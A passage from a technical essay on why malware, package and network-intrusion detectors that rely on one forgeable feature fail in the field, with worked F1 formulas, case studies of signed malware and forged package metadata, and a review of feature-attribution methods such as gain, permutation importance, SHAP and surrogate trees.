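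A baseline can be strong simply because the task is easy. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) found that a simple distance-based method was competitive with complex models on many, though not all, network traffic datasets, and suggests that some of the tasks may be less complex than researchers had assumed. A detector can reasonably rely on a single feature if that feature is hard to separate from what the detector is meant to find. Package names, certificates and port numbers are easy to separate from malicious behaviour, but a developer can't learn that from the test set.

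## What happens when the feature is removed, forged or applied by mistake

A test set fixes how often a feature appears in each class, but in the field that frequency depends on what people do. People misuse a feature when they remove it, forge it or apply it where it does not belong, or when they use a legitimate function for an attack. The resulting errors depend on the class in which the feature's frequency changes and on whether the detector treats the feature as evidence for or against a detection.

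| What happens | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positives lose a feature the detector looks for | Someone deletes the signature line from an AI-written message | Recall falls |
| Positives gain a feature that signals innocence | A criminal signs malware with a fraudulent certificate | Recall falls |
| Negatives gain a feature the detector looks for | A tool adds its signature line to human writing | False alarms rise |
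| Attackers abuse a function that honest people also use | Malware runs from a package's install script | The detector flags honest users and misses attacks that do without the function |

### F1 when the marker moves

For the marker detector from the running example, let a be the share of positives that carry the marker and b the share of negatives that do. With n positives and n negatives, there are an true positives, (1 − a)n false negatives and bn false positives. Putting these into the formula for F1 and cancelling n gives

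F1 = 2a / (1 + a + b)

On the test set, 90% of positives (a = 0.90) and 2% of negatives (b = 0.02) carry the marker, so F1 is 0.94. Suppose that in the field many positives lose the marker and some negatives gain it, so that a falls to 0.40 and b rises to 0.20. F1 is then 0.8/1.6, or 0.50. Flagging everything would score 0.67, so the detector now does worse than one that uses no features. Even if b stayed at 0.02, the detector would do worse than flagging everything once a fell below 0.51.

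The two changes do different amounts of damage at different prevalences:

| a | b | F1 at 50% prevalence | F1 at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

On balanced data, F1 falls more when positives lose the marker than when negatives gain it. At 1% prevalence the reverse is true, because there are 99 negatives for every positive. A developer who simulated misuse only on a balanced test set could therefore guard against the change that does less damage at low prevalence.

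The formula also covers a detector that flags anything that lacks a sign of innocence, if a and b stand for the shares without the sign. One example is the rule based on Mohammed and Zhang's certificate pattern, which has an F1 of 0.83. If half of the malicious files had carried the pattern instead of 4%, its F1 would have been about 0.53.

Most detectors can find at least some positives without the marker. Let c be the share of unmarked positives that the detector still catches, and suppose for simplicity that it never flags an unmarked negative. Recall is then a + (1 − a)c, and

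F1 = 2(a + (1 − a)c) / (1 + a + (1 − a)c + b)

| c | F1 on the test set (a = 0.90, b = 0.02) | F1 in the field (a = 0.40, b = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The three detectors' scores differ by at most 0.05 on the test set but by up to 0.38 in the field. When a falls, recall falls by 1 − c times as much, so c largely determines how well a detector works once the marker is removed. But c barely affects the test-set F1, because only 100 of the 1,000 test positives are unmarked. Those 100 may also be a poor guide to field performance, since positives that never had the marker can differ from positives whose marker somebody removed.

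### Certificates on malware

Code-signing certificates let a computer check who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since. A certificate authority is supposed to verify the publisher's identity before issuing one. Any detector that treats a certificate as evidence that a program is harmless, as Mohammed and Zhang's classifiers apparently did, will rate malware as safer if it is signed.

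Criminals can pay to have their malware signed. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that sold this service from at least May 2025. The group obtained certificates through Microsoft's own signing service, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities. Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours, but the group created more than a thousand, which Microsoft later revoked. Customers paid $5,000 to $9,000, and those who paid more got priority.

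One customer, a ransomware group that Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest, used the service to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers, then advertised them to people searching for Teams. The installers gave the attackers remote access to victims' machines, and they sometimes went on to deploy ransomware. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), the signing service helped criminals infect thousands of machines, and signed malware was more likely to pass security checks. Criminals were willing to pay thousands of dollars for a signature, but Microsoft did not publish detection rates for the same malware with and without one, so we can't tell how much recall any detector lost.

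Some attackers steal certificates instead. In April 2026, hackers sent malware disguised as a screenshot to support staff at DigiCert, a large certificate authority. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* reports that they used the infected system to obtain certificates from orders DigiCert had already approved for its customers. These were extended-validation certificates, which require stricter identity checks. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and linked 27 of them to the attackers, who had used 11 of those to sign malware from the Zhong Stealer family.

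The response to the theft caused the opposite error, false alarms. Microsoft added a rule to its antivirus program, Defender, to catch the compromised certificates, but the rule was too broad. *Microsoft Defender Flags DigiCert Certificates as Malware* (Underhill, 2026) explains that Defender began flagging DigiCert's legitimate root certificates, which computers use to verify other certificates, and removed them from some machines. Some organisations assumed they were infected and rebuilt whole systems. DigiCert's Hanspal (2026) stressed in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* that nobody had compromised the root certificates. The machines hadn't changed either. Defender raised false alarms because Microsoft had rushed to treat certificates, previously evidence that software was safe, as evidence of malware.

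### Package metadata

Forging the assurance a certificate gives takes money or a break-in, but a software package's metadata is easy to fake because the publisher supplies most of it. Programmers share these packages of code on public registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. The metadata includes a package's description, licence, maintainers and a link to its source code. *A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) found that malicious packages tend to have shorter descriptions, fewer authors and missing links, but it advises against relying heavily on metadata because attackers could easily fake these details once they knew that detectors checked them.

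Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuard*, measured the effect of such forgery on detectors of package confusion, an attack in which a malicious package is given a name similar to that of a popular one. They trained detectors on different groups of features and tested them on NeupaneDB, which consists mainly of publicly documented attacks, and ConfuDB, which contains harder cases that security analysts had reviewed. Then they changed the forgeable fields of every malicious package to look benign, left the honest packages unchanged, and measured recall again.

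| Features | NeupaneDB: F1 before forgery | NeupaneDB: recall before and after | ConfuDB: F1 before forgery | ConfuDB: recall before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.75 | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.56, 0.56 |
| Name and forgeable metadata | 0.92 | 0.91, 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.60, 0.41 |
| Name, context and dates | 0.91 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| Name, context, dates and forgeable metadata | 0.93 | 0.91, 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60, 0.45 |
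| Name, context, dates and package contents | 0.92 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.61, 0.61 |
| All of these | 0.93 | 0.92, 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.64, 0.43 |

The second and third detectors are real counterparts to the marker and content detectors. Their F1 scores on NeupaneDB differ by 0.01, yet forgery reduces one detector's recall to 0.11 and leaves the other's at 0.90. With a recall of 0.11, F1 for the malicious class can't exceed 0.20, even with perfect precision.

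Li and colleagues recommend the detector that uses every feature, arguing that package contents can override forged metadata. Their results seem to support this only on NeupaneDB. On ConfuDB, the full detector lost 0.20 of its recall, slightly more than the version without package contents. The detector that used package contents but not the forgeable fields lost no recall on either dataset, and its F1 before forgery was only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the full detector's. It looks like a good choice wherever forgery is likely.

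The test is severe, since real attackers would not all forge every field. But the unchanged recall figures were guaranteed, because forging fields that a detector doesn't use can't change its output. They don't measure recall against an attacker who manages to fake the remaining features.

### Install scripts

Attackers abuse install scripts, which honest developers use to finish setting up their software. When a programmer installs an npm package, npm automatically runs any install scripts that the package declares, with all of the programmer's privileges. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) found install scripts in 2.2% of about 1.5 million npm packages and in 93.9% of 3,635 known malicious ones.

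These figures are close to those of the running example. A detector that flagged every package with an install script would have a = 0.939 and b = 0.022, for an F1 of 0.96 on balanced data. If one package in a thousand were malicious, its precision would be 4% and its F1 0.08. Its false alarms would also include widely used packages. Zahan and colleagues found install scripts in 362 of 14,892 popular packages, and those 362 averaged 34.6 million downloads in a year. Searching the scripts for suspicious keywords helped only somewhat, because only 11 of the 74 packages with matches were malicious.

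The rule also misses every attack that doesn't use an install script, and how many do varies from one collection to another:

- In the benchmark that Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, assembled, 81.6% of 6,420 malicious npm package versions declared one. The other 1,184 did not. With b still at 0.022, the rule's F1 would be 0.89.
- *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023) found installation hooks in 58% of its malicious PyPI packages and 1% of those that its detectors flagged as benign, which gives an F1 of 0.73. It had found only 20 malicious PyPI packages, so this is a rough figure.
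- RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, has no comparable install step. All of the malicious Ruby packages in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) acted when a program ran them, so the rule would have caught none.

Guo and colleagues tested working detectors on their benchmark, which also included 7,288 popular benign packages. GuardDog was one of the best, with an F1 of 93.3%. Two of its 22 rules produced over 90% of its detections, and one of them looks for abuse of install scripts. GuardDog limits false alarms with a list of known legitimate scripts, and its precision was 97.0%. But it caught only 7% of the packages that build and run code while a program is running, a behaviour its rules were not designed to cover. The F1 may also overstate GuardDog's performance somewhat, because the researchers used it and another tool to locate the code that experts reviewed when checking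 the malicious labels.

One explanation for false alarms is that detectors flag what code can do, which doesn't establish its intent. A function that runs system commands can build a program or give an attacker control of the machine, and the call looks the same in both cases. One configuration of the tool Packj flags packages that use any of a long list of sensitive functions. It caught 98.7% of the malicious packages but also flagged 6,234 benign ones, or 86% of all the benign packages.

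### Drift without an adversary

A marker can also become more or less common without anyone trying to fool a detector. A software company may change a default template, or a tool may start marking work it did not produce, as when Copilot's co-author line appeared on commits that humans had written. The same change has the same effect on F1 whether or not it is deliberate. The motive matters when the detector is retrained, because retraining on recent data may deal with a new template, whereas an attacker can respond to the retrained detector.

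Detectors of AI browsing agents, which use websites on a person's behalf, could be vulnerable to drift. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven agents and 56 students booking flights, shopping and posting in forums on a test website. A classifier that used only their behaviour, such as typing, scrolling and mouse movement, had an F1 of 0.9994.

Much of that behaviour comes from settings that a developer could change in an update. The source code of one agent, Skyvern, sets a delay of 10 milliseconds between keystrokes. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome normally filled in text fields without typing, but it used keystrokes when the prompt asked for them. It then typed far faster than any human, so it would still have been easy to detect by a different feature. Wang and colleagues kept the two open-source agents at fixed versions and tested the classifier on a random fifth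 of the recordings, so the score doesn't show whether the detector would still work after the agents are updated. They acknowledge that future agents may behave more like humans.

It can be hard to tell drift from evasion. One decision-tree detector in the npm study fell from 87.15% in 2021 to 39.49% in 2023. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to malware becoming simpler and harder to distinguish from ordinary packages. They also found no evasion technique in 80.3% of the malicious packages. They suggest that attackers had little need for one because npm does not require a scan before publication. Most of these attackers were probably not responding to any detector.

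Training a detector on old items and testing it on recent ones gives a fair estimate of the damage from past drift, but it can't estimate how attackers will respond once the detector is deployed.

### When one feature is enough

A detector can reasonably depend on a single feature if that feature is impractical to fake or the harm is impossible without it. Such a detector would be simple, fast and easy to check, and adding weaker features could make it worse, as the forgeable metadata did on ConfuDB.

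Security researchers often argue that a defense is useful if it makes attacks more expensive. *ConfuGuard* (2025), which uses metadata to detect package confusion, makes this argument while granting that attackers can get around its signals. But a high price deters only attackers who stand to gain less than they pay. A $9,000 signing fee comes to $9 per machine if the malware infects a thousand machines. Having to pay was also not new. *Issued for Abuse* (2018) found ordinary certificates trading for a few hundred dollars and extended-validation ones for a few thousand. The price may still stop attackers with less money, but ransomware groups could evidently afford it, and the DigiCert thieves avoided paying it.

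A feature can also be hard to forge but easy to leave out. Some AI agents, for example, identify themselves to websites with a cryptographic signature. Wang and colleagues point out that the scheme is voluntary, so a malicious operator can choose not to sign. Because the signature is hard to forge, a detector that relies on it would raise few false alarms, but it would miss every agent that doesn't sign. If 40% of agents signed their requests, the detector's F1 would be 0.57 even with no false alarms.

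The argument that a feature is inseparable from the harm fails for install scripts, since more than a thousand malicious packages in the npm benchmark didn't use them. It is more plausible for data theft, because a package can't steal data without reading it and sending it somewhere. The decision-tree detector caught 3.2% of packages that only collected data and 79.3% of those that both collected and sent it. But a detector can only look for particular forms of this behaviour, so a package may steal data without showing the features the tool measures. GENIE, a tool with a strict definition of data theft, had a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 46.1% on the whole benchmark. Legitimate software may also behave in the same way. For example, ordinary login software calls the same functions as programs that steal passwords.

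To defend a single-feature detector, a developer must show that the share of positives with the feature (a) stays high and the share of negatives with it (b) stays low after people have a reason to change them. If b is 0.02, a must be at least 0.835 to keep F1 at 0.90 or above on balanced data, so no more than about one positive in six can lack the feature. When positives are rarer, b must be much lower to keep the same F1. A high F1 on data collected beforehand doesn't show that a and b will stay that way. The developer needs evidence from attackers who know about the detector, or a convincing account of why such attackers couldn't change the feature.

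Package age comes closer to meeting this standard than the licence or maintainer fields, because an attacker can't easily backdate a package. Li and colleagues assume these dates are impossible or impractical to forge, but they admit that an attacker could prepare an account long in advance. Age would also be a poor feature on its own, since every legitimate package is new when first published.

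## How feature attribution ranks what a detector uses

Unlike a one-feature baseline, feature attribution examines the detector itself. It scores each feature by how much it contributes to the detector's output or accuracy, and the developer can rank the features by these scores. Attribution methods define contribution differently, so they can rank the same detector's features in different orders.

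### Gain importance

Many detectors are tree ensembles, such as random forests and XGBoost models. A tree classifies an item through a series of splits, each comparing one feature with a threshold. At each step in building a tree, the training algorithm picks the split that most reduces the prediction error, and the size of that reduction is the split's gain. A feature's gain importance is the sum of the gains of all the splits that use it. Calculating it requires only the finished trees and their gains, and the result is never negative.

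Gain takes almost no extra computation, because training has already calculated it, but it tends to favour features with many values. A feature with thousands of values offers thousands of places to split, so one of them is likely to reduce the error by luck. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) confirmed this bias in the version of gain that scikit-learn, a popular library, used by default for random forests. *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (2023) proves that even a random split on a feature unrelated to the label almost always has a positive gain. File size therefore has an advantage over a yes-or-no marker, though the marker may be the feature the developer needs to find.

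Gain can also rank two equally simple features in the wrong order. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give the example of a tree that scores a patient's risk of a disease:

| | No cough | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 0 | 10 |
| Fever | 0 | 90 |

If the four combinations of cough and fever are equally common, a cough raises the average score by 50 and a fever raises it by 40, so cough matters more. The tree splits on cough first, which reduces the mean squared error by 625, and then on fever, which reduces it by another 800. Gain ranks fever first because it credits most of the symptoms' joint effect to whichever feature the tree splits on last. Without the extra 10 points for a cough, the tree would depend less on cough, yet cough's gain would rise to 800.

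### Permutation importance

To measure a feature's permutation importance, the developer scores the detector on the test set, shuffles that feature's values among the items, and scores the same detector again. The drop in the score is the feature's importance. The developer can use any score, such as F1 or the recall of one class.

In the running example, 920 of the 2,000 test items carry the marker. After shuffling, about 46% of both the positives and the negatives have it, so a and b are both 0.46. The marker detector's F1, given by 2a/(1 + a + b), falls from 0.94 to 0.48, while the content detector's F1 doesn't change. Permutation importance therefore distinguishes the two detectors, which no measure computed from their four counts could do.

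Shuffling takes the marker from half of the marked positives and gives it to nearly half of the negatives. Real misuse may never produce that mixture, so the drop of 0.46 does not predict the drop in the field. The method also has trouble with correlated features, as *Regression Trees Know Calculus* (2024) notes. If two features carry the same information, shuffling one may barely lower the score because the detector still has the other.

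### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper in game theory on how to divide a payoff among players who produced it together. For a detector, the players are features and the payoff can be accuracy above chance. Suppose a detector has two features and a balanced test set, on which guessing has an accuracy of 0.50:

| Features available | Accuracy | Accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|
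| Neither | 0.50 | 0 |
| A | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.45 |

A feature's contribution depends on when it joins. A adds 0.44 if it comes first but only 0.35 if B is already there. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

A: ½ × (0.44 + 0.35) = 0.395

B: ½ × (0.10 + 0.01) = 0.055

The two values add up to the full 0.45, and A's value is 88% of that total. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) applies the same two-player formula to accuracy, with groups of pixels as the players.

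With M features, the average runs over every order in which they could join. Write v(S) for the payoff from a set of features S. The credit for feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

SHAP applies this formula to a single prediction. The payoff v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. For a patient with both a cough and a fever, the risk score is 90 and the average over all patients is 25, so SHAP divides 65 points between the two features. The expected score is 50 if only the cough is known and 45 if only the fever is known. Cough therefore receives ½ × [(50 − 25) + (90 − 45)] = 35 points, and fever receives the other 30.

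To rank features for a whole detector, developers usually average each feature's absolute SHAP value over the items. In the disease example this gives 25 for cough and 20 for fever, which is the right order. Computing SHAP values directly is slow when there are many features, because each added feature doubles the number of sets. Lundberg, Erion and Lee found a faster method for trees, which computes the SHAP values for one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

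SHAP divides credit for the detector's output among its features, whether or not the output is correct. A feature that often pushes the detector towards the wrong answer can therefore rank high. This is an advantage when looking for dependence, but it means a feature's share of SHAP credit is not interchangeable with its share of the detector's accuracy.

### A surrogate decision tree

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. *ReasonX* (2026) builds one in a few lines of code by running the detector on a set of items and fitting a small decision tree to its predictions instead of the true labels. A person can then read the tree's rules. *UNAD+* (2026), a framework for detecting network attacks, offers such a tree as a way to notice that a classifier relies too heavily on a few features.

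The main check on a surrogate is its fidelity, or how closely its answers match the detector's. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) describes Trustee, a tool that searches for a tree with high fidelity. Trustee fits a tree to a sample of the detector's answers, finds the items on which the two disagree, adds those items to the data and fits again. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree that best matches the detector and prunes it to the few branches that cover the most items. It repeats this process about ten times and returns the tree that agrees best with the others.

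Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to a published neural network that distinguishes virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic using 784 bytes per sample. A decision tree that used only three of those bytes reproduced the network's decisions on the test set with a fidelity of 1.00, measured by F1. The three bytes had little to do with VPNs. Most of the VPN samples lacked a header that all the others had, so the same byte position held a protocol number in one class and part of a hardware address in the other.

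They then overwrote the three bytes in the VPN samples with values typical of the other class. The tree predicted that the network would misclassify all of these samples, but the network's average F1 stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.734 when they altered the first 64 bytes and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128. The network had many shortcuts in the headers and did not depend on any three of them. The tree correctly identified the kind of evidence the network relied on but greatly understated how many features it used.

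The same thing happened with a random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 to recognise attacks such as Heartbleed, which tricks a server into sending back private data from its memory. The surrogate tree identified every Heartbleed sample by the size of the largest packet in the server's reply. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with similar packet sizes but closed each connection promptly, which shortened the gaps between packets. The forest's recall on Heartbleed fell from 1.0 to 0. The tree's rule would still have caught these attacks, so the forest must have depended on something the rule left out.

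Fidelity can't rule out such failures, because it measures agreement only on the data that the developer supplies. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a related problem in networks that predict quantities. A surrogate could closely match a network's outputs and still miss what made the network more accurate than simpler models.

Surrogates are more convincing when several different detectors yield the same tree, because the agreement suggests that the problem comes from the data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) extracted trees from four models trained on campus network traffic, and the top parts were identical. All four used time-to-live, a counter in each packet, because almost all the machines that produced benign traffic had the same value. The researchers collected new data to remove this shortcut, and the new trees again agreed, this time on the initial window size of the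 return traffic.

### From a ranking to a concentration figure

A ranking shows which features come first, but not by how much. To measure that, divide the credit of the top k features by the credit of all of them:

concentration(k) = (credit of the k highest-ranked features) / (total credit)

The credits must be positive, so SHAP users take mean absolute values. In the Shapley example, concentration(1) is 88%. If four features have mean absolute SHAP values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02, concentration(1) is 60% and concentration(2) is 90%. Reporting both figures is sensible, since a detector that relies on two markers may look moderately safe if only concentration(1) is reported.

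*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested whether concentration of credit in a few features predicts failure when data change. It studied models whose outputs should include the right answer at a fixed rate, and measured how far that rate fell. For gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects its predecessors' errors, the top feature's share of credit had a correlation of 0.833 with the drop. The top-two and top-three shares predicted it less well, because one task had 77–85% of its credit in a few features and almost no drop. The correlation was only 0.43 for neural networks and 0.30 for random forests. A random forest trains its trees independently, so each tree may depend heavily on a different feature while the average looks well spread. A threshold such as "investigate above 50%" therefore shouldn't carry over from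 one kind of model to another.

The figure also depends on what counts as one feature. Mohammed and Zhang's classifiers relied on several byte patterns from the same kind of certificate, and each pattern had its own line in the ranking. Adding up their credit would measure dependence on certificates, which is what matters if criminals can buy them. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that someone can deliberately change a feature's SHAP rank by choosing how to divide its values into ranges. Developers should decide how to group features before they look at the ranking.

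### Averages and missing signs

A global ranking averages over items, so the largest class dominates it. Suppose 99% of items are benign and 1% belong to a rare attack, and a marker has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.02 on benign items and 0.50 on the attack. Its mean over all items is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.50, or about 0.025. A feature with a value of 0.03 on both classes would outrank it, even though the detector may recognise the attack by the marker alone. Computing a separate ranking for each class avoids this.

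*Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD* (2026) applied feature attribution to a network intrusion detector. Over all classes, the leading features included web traffic, connection counts and error rates. File-transfer traffic was not listed among them, but it made the detector more likely to report a user-to-root attack, a rare class in which someone with an ordinary account gains administrator rights, while web traffic made such a report less likely.

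The global chart used absolute values, so it couldn't show that web traffic counted against an attack. The sign of a feature's effect determines whether attackers gain by removing the feature or by forging it. A signed average can also mislead, because positive and negative effects may cancel out. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection* (2026) instead plots every app as a point, coloured by whether it requests a given permission. When points of one colour fall on both sides of zero, the permission pushes the prediction towards malware in some apps and away from it in others.

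A developer can also misread what a feature measures. A message's line count, for instance, may actually reflect whether the message ends with a signature.

### Correlated features

SHAP has to fill in values for the features it treats as unknown. *Interventional* SHAP takes these values from other items, ignoring any relationship with the known features. *Conditional* SHAP averages over items that share the known values. The two methods agree when features are independent, but malware features are not. For example, packing a program changes its byte counts, randomness and readable text at once.

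Mohseni, Raff and Gaur work out how conditional SHAP divides credit among features that carry the same information (*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, September 2026). Suppose a detector uses one feature, and the dataset has m − 1 others that carry exactly the same information. Under conditional SHAP, knowing any of the m features is as good as knowing the one the detector uses, so only the first to join adds anything. Each is first in 1/m of the orders, so each gets a 1/m share, including the one the detector uses. Four perfect copies of a marker would reduce its share from 100% to 20% without changing the detector's output.

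Mohseni and colleagues tested this on Windows malware detectors built with two boosting programs, LightGBM and XGBoost. Both detectors were accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.95 on all three datasets. On one of them, EMBER-2018, they added exact copies of features and compared the credit before and after. For 20 features with one copy each, the originals' total credit in LightGBM fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5% and almost exactly the predicted half. As they increased the number of copies to 100, the average loss was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost. XGBoost's results were much more erratic, with some groups of features losing over 80% of their credit and others briefly gaining some.

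The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the results by how the trees split between originals and copies, which implies that they fitted the trees with the copies present. In that case the trees did use the copies, and it was correct to give the copies credit. The result still matters for concentration, because duplicates can make a detector that depends on a few features appear to rely on many. Grouping the originals with their copies largely corrects this, since together they had a credit of 4.32, close to the 4.08 before the copying.

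Correlation can also have the opposite effect, concentrating credit on one feature almost at random. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) traces this to the way boosting builds its trees in sequence. If the first tree happens to split on feature A instead of a closely correlated feature B, the split removes most of the error that either could explain, but the remaining error slightly favours A. Later trees keep splitting on A, and its advantage grows with the number of trees. Retraining with a different random seed can rank B first with almost no change in accuracy.

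One remedy is to train many models independently and average their SHAP values. On a breast cancer dataset, this raised the stability of the ranking between repeated runs from 0.376 to 0.925, where 1 is perfect. Simply retraining with different seeds and averaging did nearly as well. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and a developer deploying a particular detector needs to know whether that detector uses feature A. The detector's own ranking may be right about that, even if the model came to use A rather than feature B by chance. The average is more useful as a warning that the next version may depend on B.

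### Impossible inputs

Mohseni and colleagues also prove that conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the detector never uses. The marker detector outputs 1 for marked items and 0 for the rest, and its average output is 0.46. Suppose 80% of the items with another feature, R, also have the marker. Conditional SHAP then gives R a credit of ½ × (0.80 − 0.46), or 0.17, for an item with R. If only 20% of the items with R had the marker in another dataset with the same average, the credit would be −0.13. R would then appear to count against a detection, although the detector is the same and still ignores R.

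Interventional SHAP gives an unused feature no credit, because changing that feature has no effect on the output. This makes it the better choice for finding out what a detector uses. But it evaluates the detector on mixtures of features from different files, and many of these mixtures could not exist as real programs, so the detector never learned to score them sensibly.

An unfamiliar mixture of features can still be relevant if attackers can produce it. They can produce signed malware, which may have been rare in the training data, but not a file whose byte counts contradict its contents.

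Network data obey strict rules: a duration can't be negative, the largest packet can't be smaller than the average one, and only TCP traffic can have TCP flags. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much it matters when attribution methods use inputs that break such rules. It compared the standard version of each method with a "protocol-aware" version designed to follow them, across four datasets and three kinds of detector: neural networks, random forests and XGBoost.

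The clearest effect was on LIME, a method that makes random variations of one item, records the detector's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. In 6 of the 12 combinations of dataset and detector, standard LIME listed the same leading features on every run. With protocol-aware variations, the average overlap between runs in those six cases fell from 1.0 to 0.575. The perfect repeatability came from how LIME chose its variations and was not a sign of reliability.

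El-Mahmoud and colleagues also correlated each feature's credit with the change in the detector's output when they replaced the feature with its mean. For LIME, the correlation changed sign between the standard and protocol-aware versions in 5 of the 12 comparisons, including those for all four neural networks. SHAP's correlation was much steadier on the neural networks, averaging 0.63 in the standard version and 0.62 in the protocol-aware one.

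Feature rankings often differed between combinations of detector and attribution method, with an average rank correlation of 0.217 for the standard methods and 0.366 for the protocol-aware ones. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because different detectors may use different features. But LIME and SHAP also disagreed about a single neural network on NSL-KDD, where their rankings had a correlation of −0.137, and that disagreement came from the methods because the detector was the same.

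The audit does not show that impossible inputs caused all of these changes. Protocol-aware LIME sampled variations differently as well as repairing them, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often the standard methods broke the rules. They also left out the random seeds and data splits needed to repeat the work exactly.

### Explanations that leak the label

SHAP and LIME explain the score for a chosen class, and the choice of class can give the reader information. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) illustrate this in *Don't be fooled* with a hospital note that reads "denies chest pain". Suppose that, given the full note, the patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. An explanation of the class "will return" gives "denies" a low score because the word counts against that class. A reader who sees only the top-scoring words sees "chest pain" and may put the chance at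 80%.

The same effect can distort a test of how much a detector relies on a few features. A developer might keep only the top few features of each item and check how well they predict the label. If the explanation for each item used its true class, selecting the top features removes evidence against that class, so the remaining features look more predictive than they are. Jethani and colleagues found this pattern in heart recordings, retinal images and hospital notes, where the top features from several common methods predicted the label better than all the features together. Errors in the model that scored the subsets may explain some of the excess, but the excess was smaller for methods that don't depend on a class.

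For a detector, the simplest precaution is to explain the same class, such as "malicious", for every item. Jethani and colleagues accept class-based methods for that purpose. An analyst reviewing a single alert should also see the strongest evidence against it.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct feature ranking for an ordinary detector, so researchers test attribution methods on artificial cases where they know it. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of birds, assigned the labels at random, and added an artifact such as a watermark or a blur to the positive images. A network could then beat guessing only by using the artifact. Of 100 networks, 70 had an accuracy above 95%, and a correct method should have given nearly all the credit to the altered area. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but it gave that area only 69% of the credit on average. The area covered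 40% of the image, so assigning credit at random would have given it 40%.

The methods also found a watermark more easily when it was present than when the network was relying on its absence. That is a concern for detectors that flag anything lacking a feature typical of harmless cases. In a similar test on text, only the words "a" and "the" predicted the label. Those words received 8.6% of the total attention weight, which some language models assign across the words in a text. This was barely more than their 7.9% share of the text.

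In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object to tests that rely on trained networks, because a network can reach perfect accuracy using only some of the features researchers planted. They instead set a network's weights by hand, so they knew exactly which pixels affected the output. Attribution methods still disagreed. One version of SHAP highlighted the right pixels but gave positive credit to some and negative credit to others that had the same effect.

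These tests used images and text, and SHAP may do better on a table of 50 features. To find out, developers can follow Zhou and colleagues' advice and first test the method on a model that is certain to use a known feature. They would shuffle the labels in their own data, add a marker to the samples now labeled positive, train the detector and run the attribution. If the marker gets only 60% of the credit in this test, a 60% share for one feature in the real detector could mean that the detector depends entirely on that feature.

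## Testing dependence by taking features away

A removal test measures how much a detector's performance changes without a feature, which is closer to the damage from misuse than the feature's share of credit is. A developer can either mask the feature, by keeping the trained detector and overwriting the feature's values in the test set, or leave the feature out of the data and train a new detector. Papers often call both methods "ablation", but a feature can matter a lot in one and not at all in the other.

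### Masking and retraining

Each test compares the original detector's score with a different alternative:

masking loss = original score − score of the same detector with the feature masked

retraining loss = original score − score of a new detector trained without the feature

Masking a feature measures how much the current detector depends on it. If people stop using a marker, the deployed detector stays the same, so the drop in F1 under masking is a better guide to the damage than the drop after retraining. Retraining without the feature measures whether the other features can replace it, which helps a developer decide whether to drop an easily forged feature from the next version.

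Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derive formulas for both losses in a linear model. Each feature has a weight β, and Δ sets how much the features overlap, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). They express each loss as the square root of the increase in mean squared error:

masking loss = β√(2 × variance of the feature)

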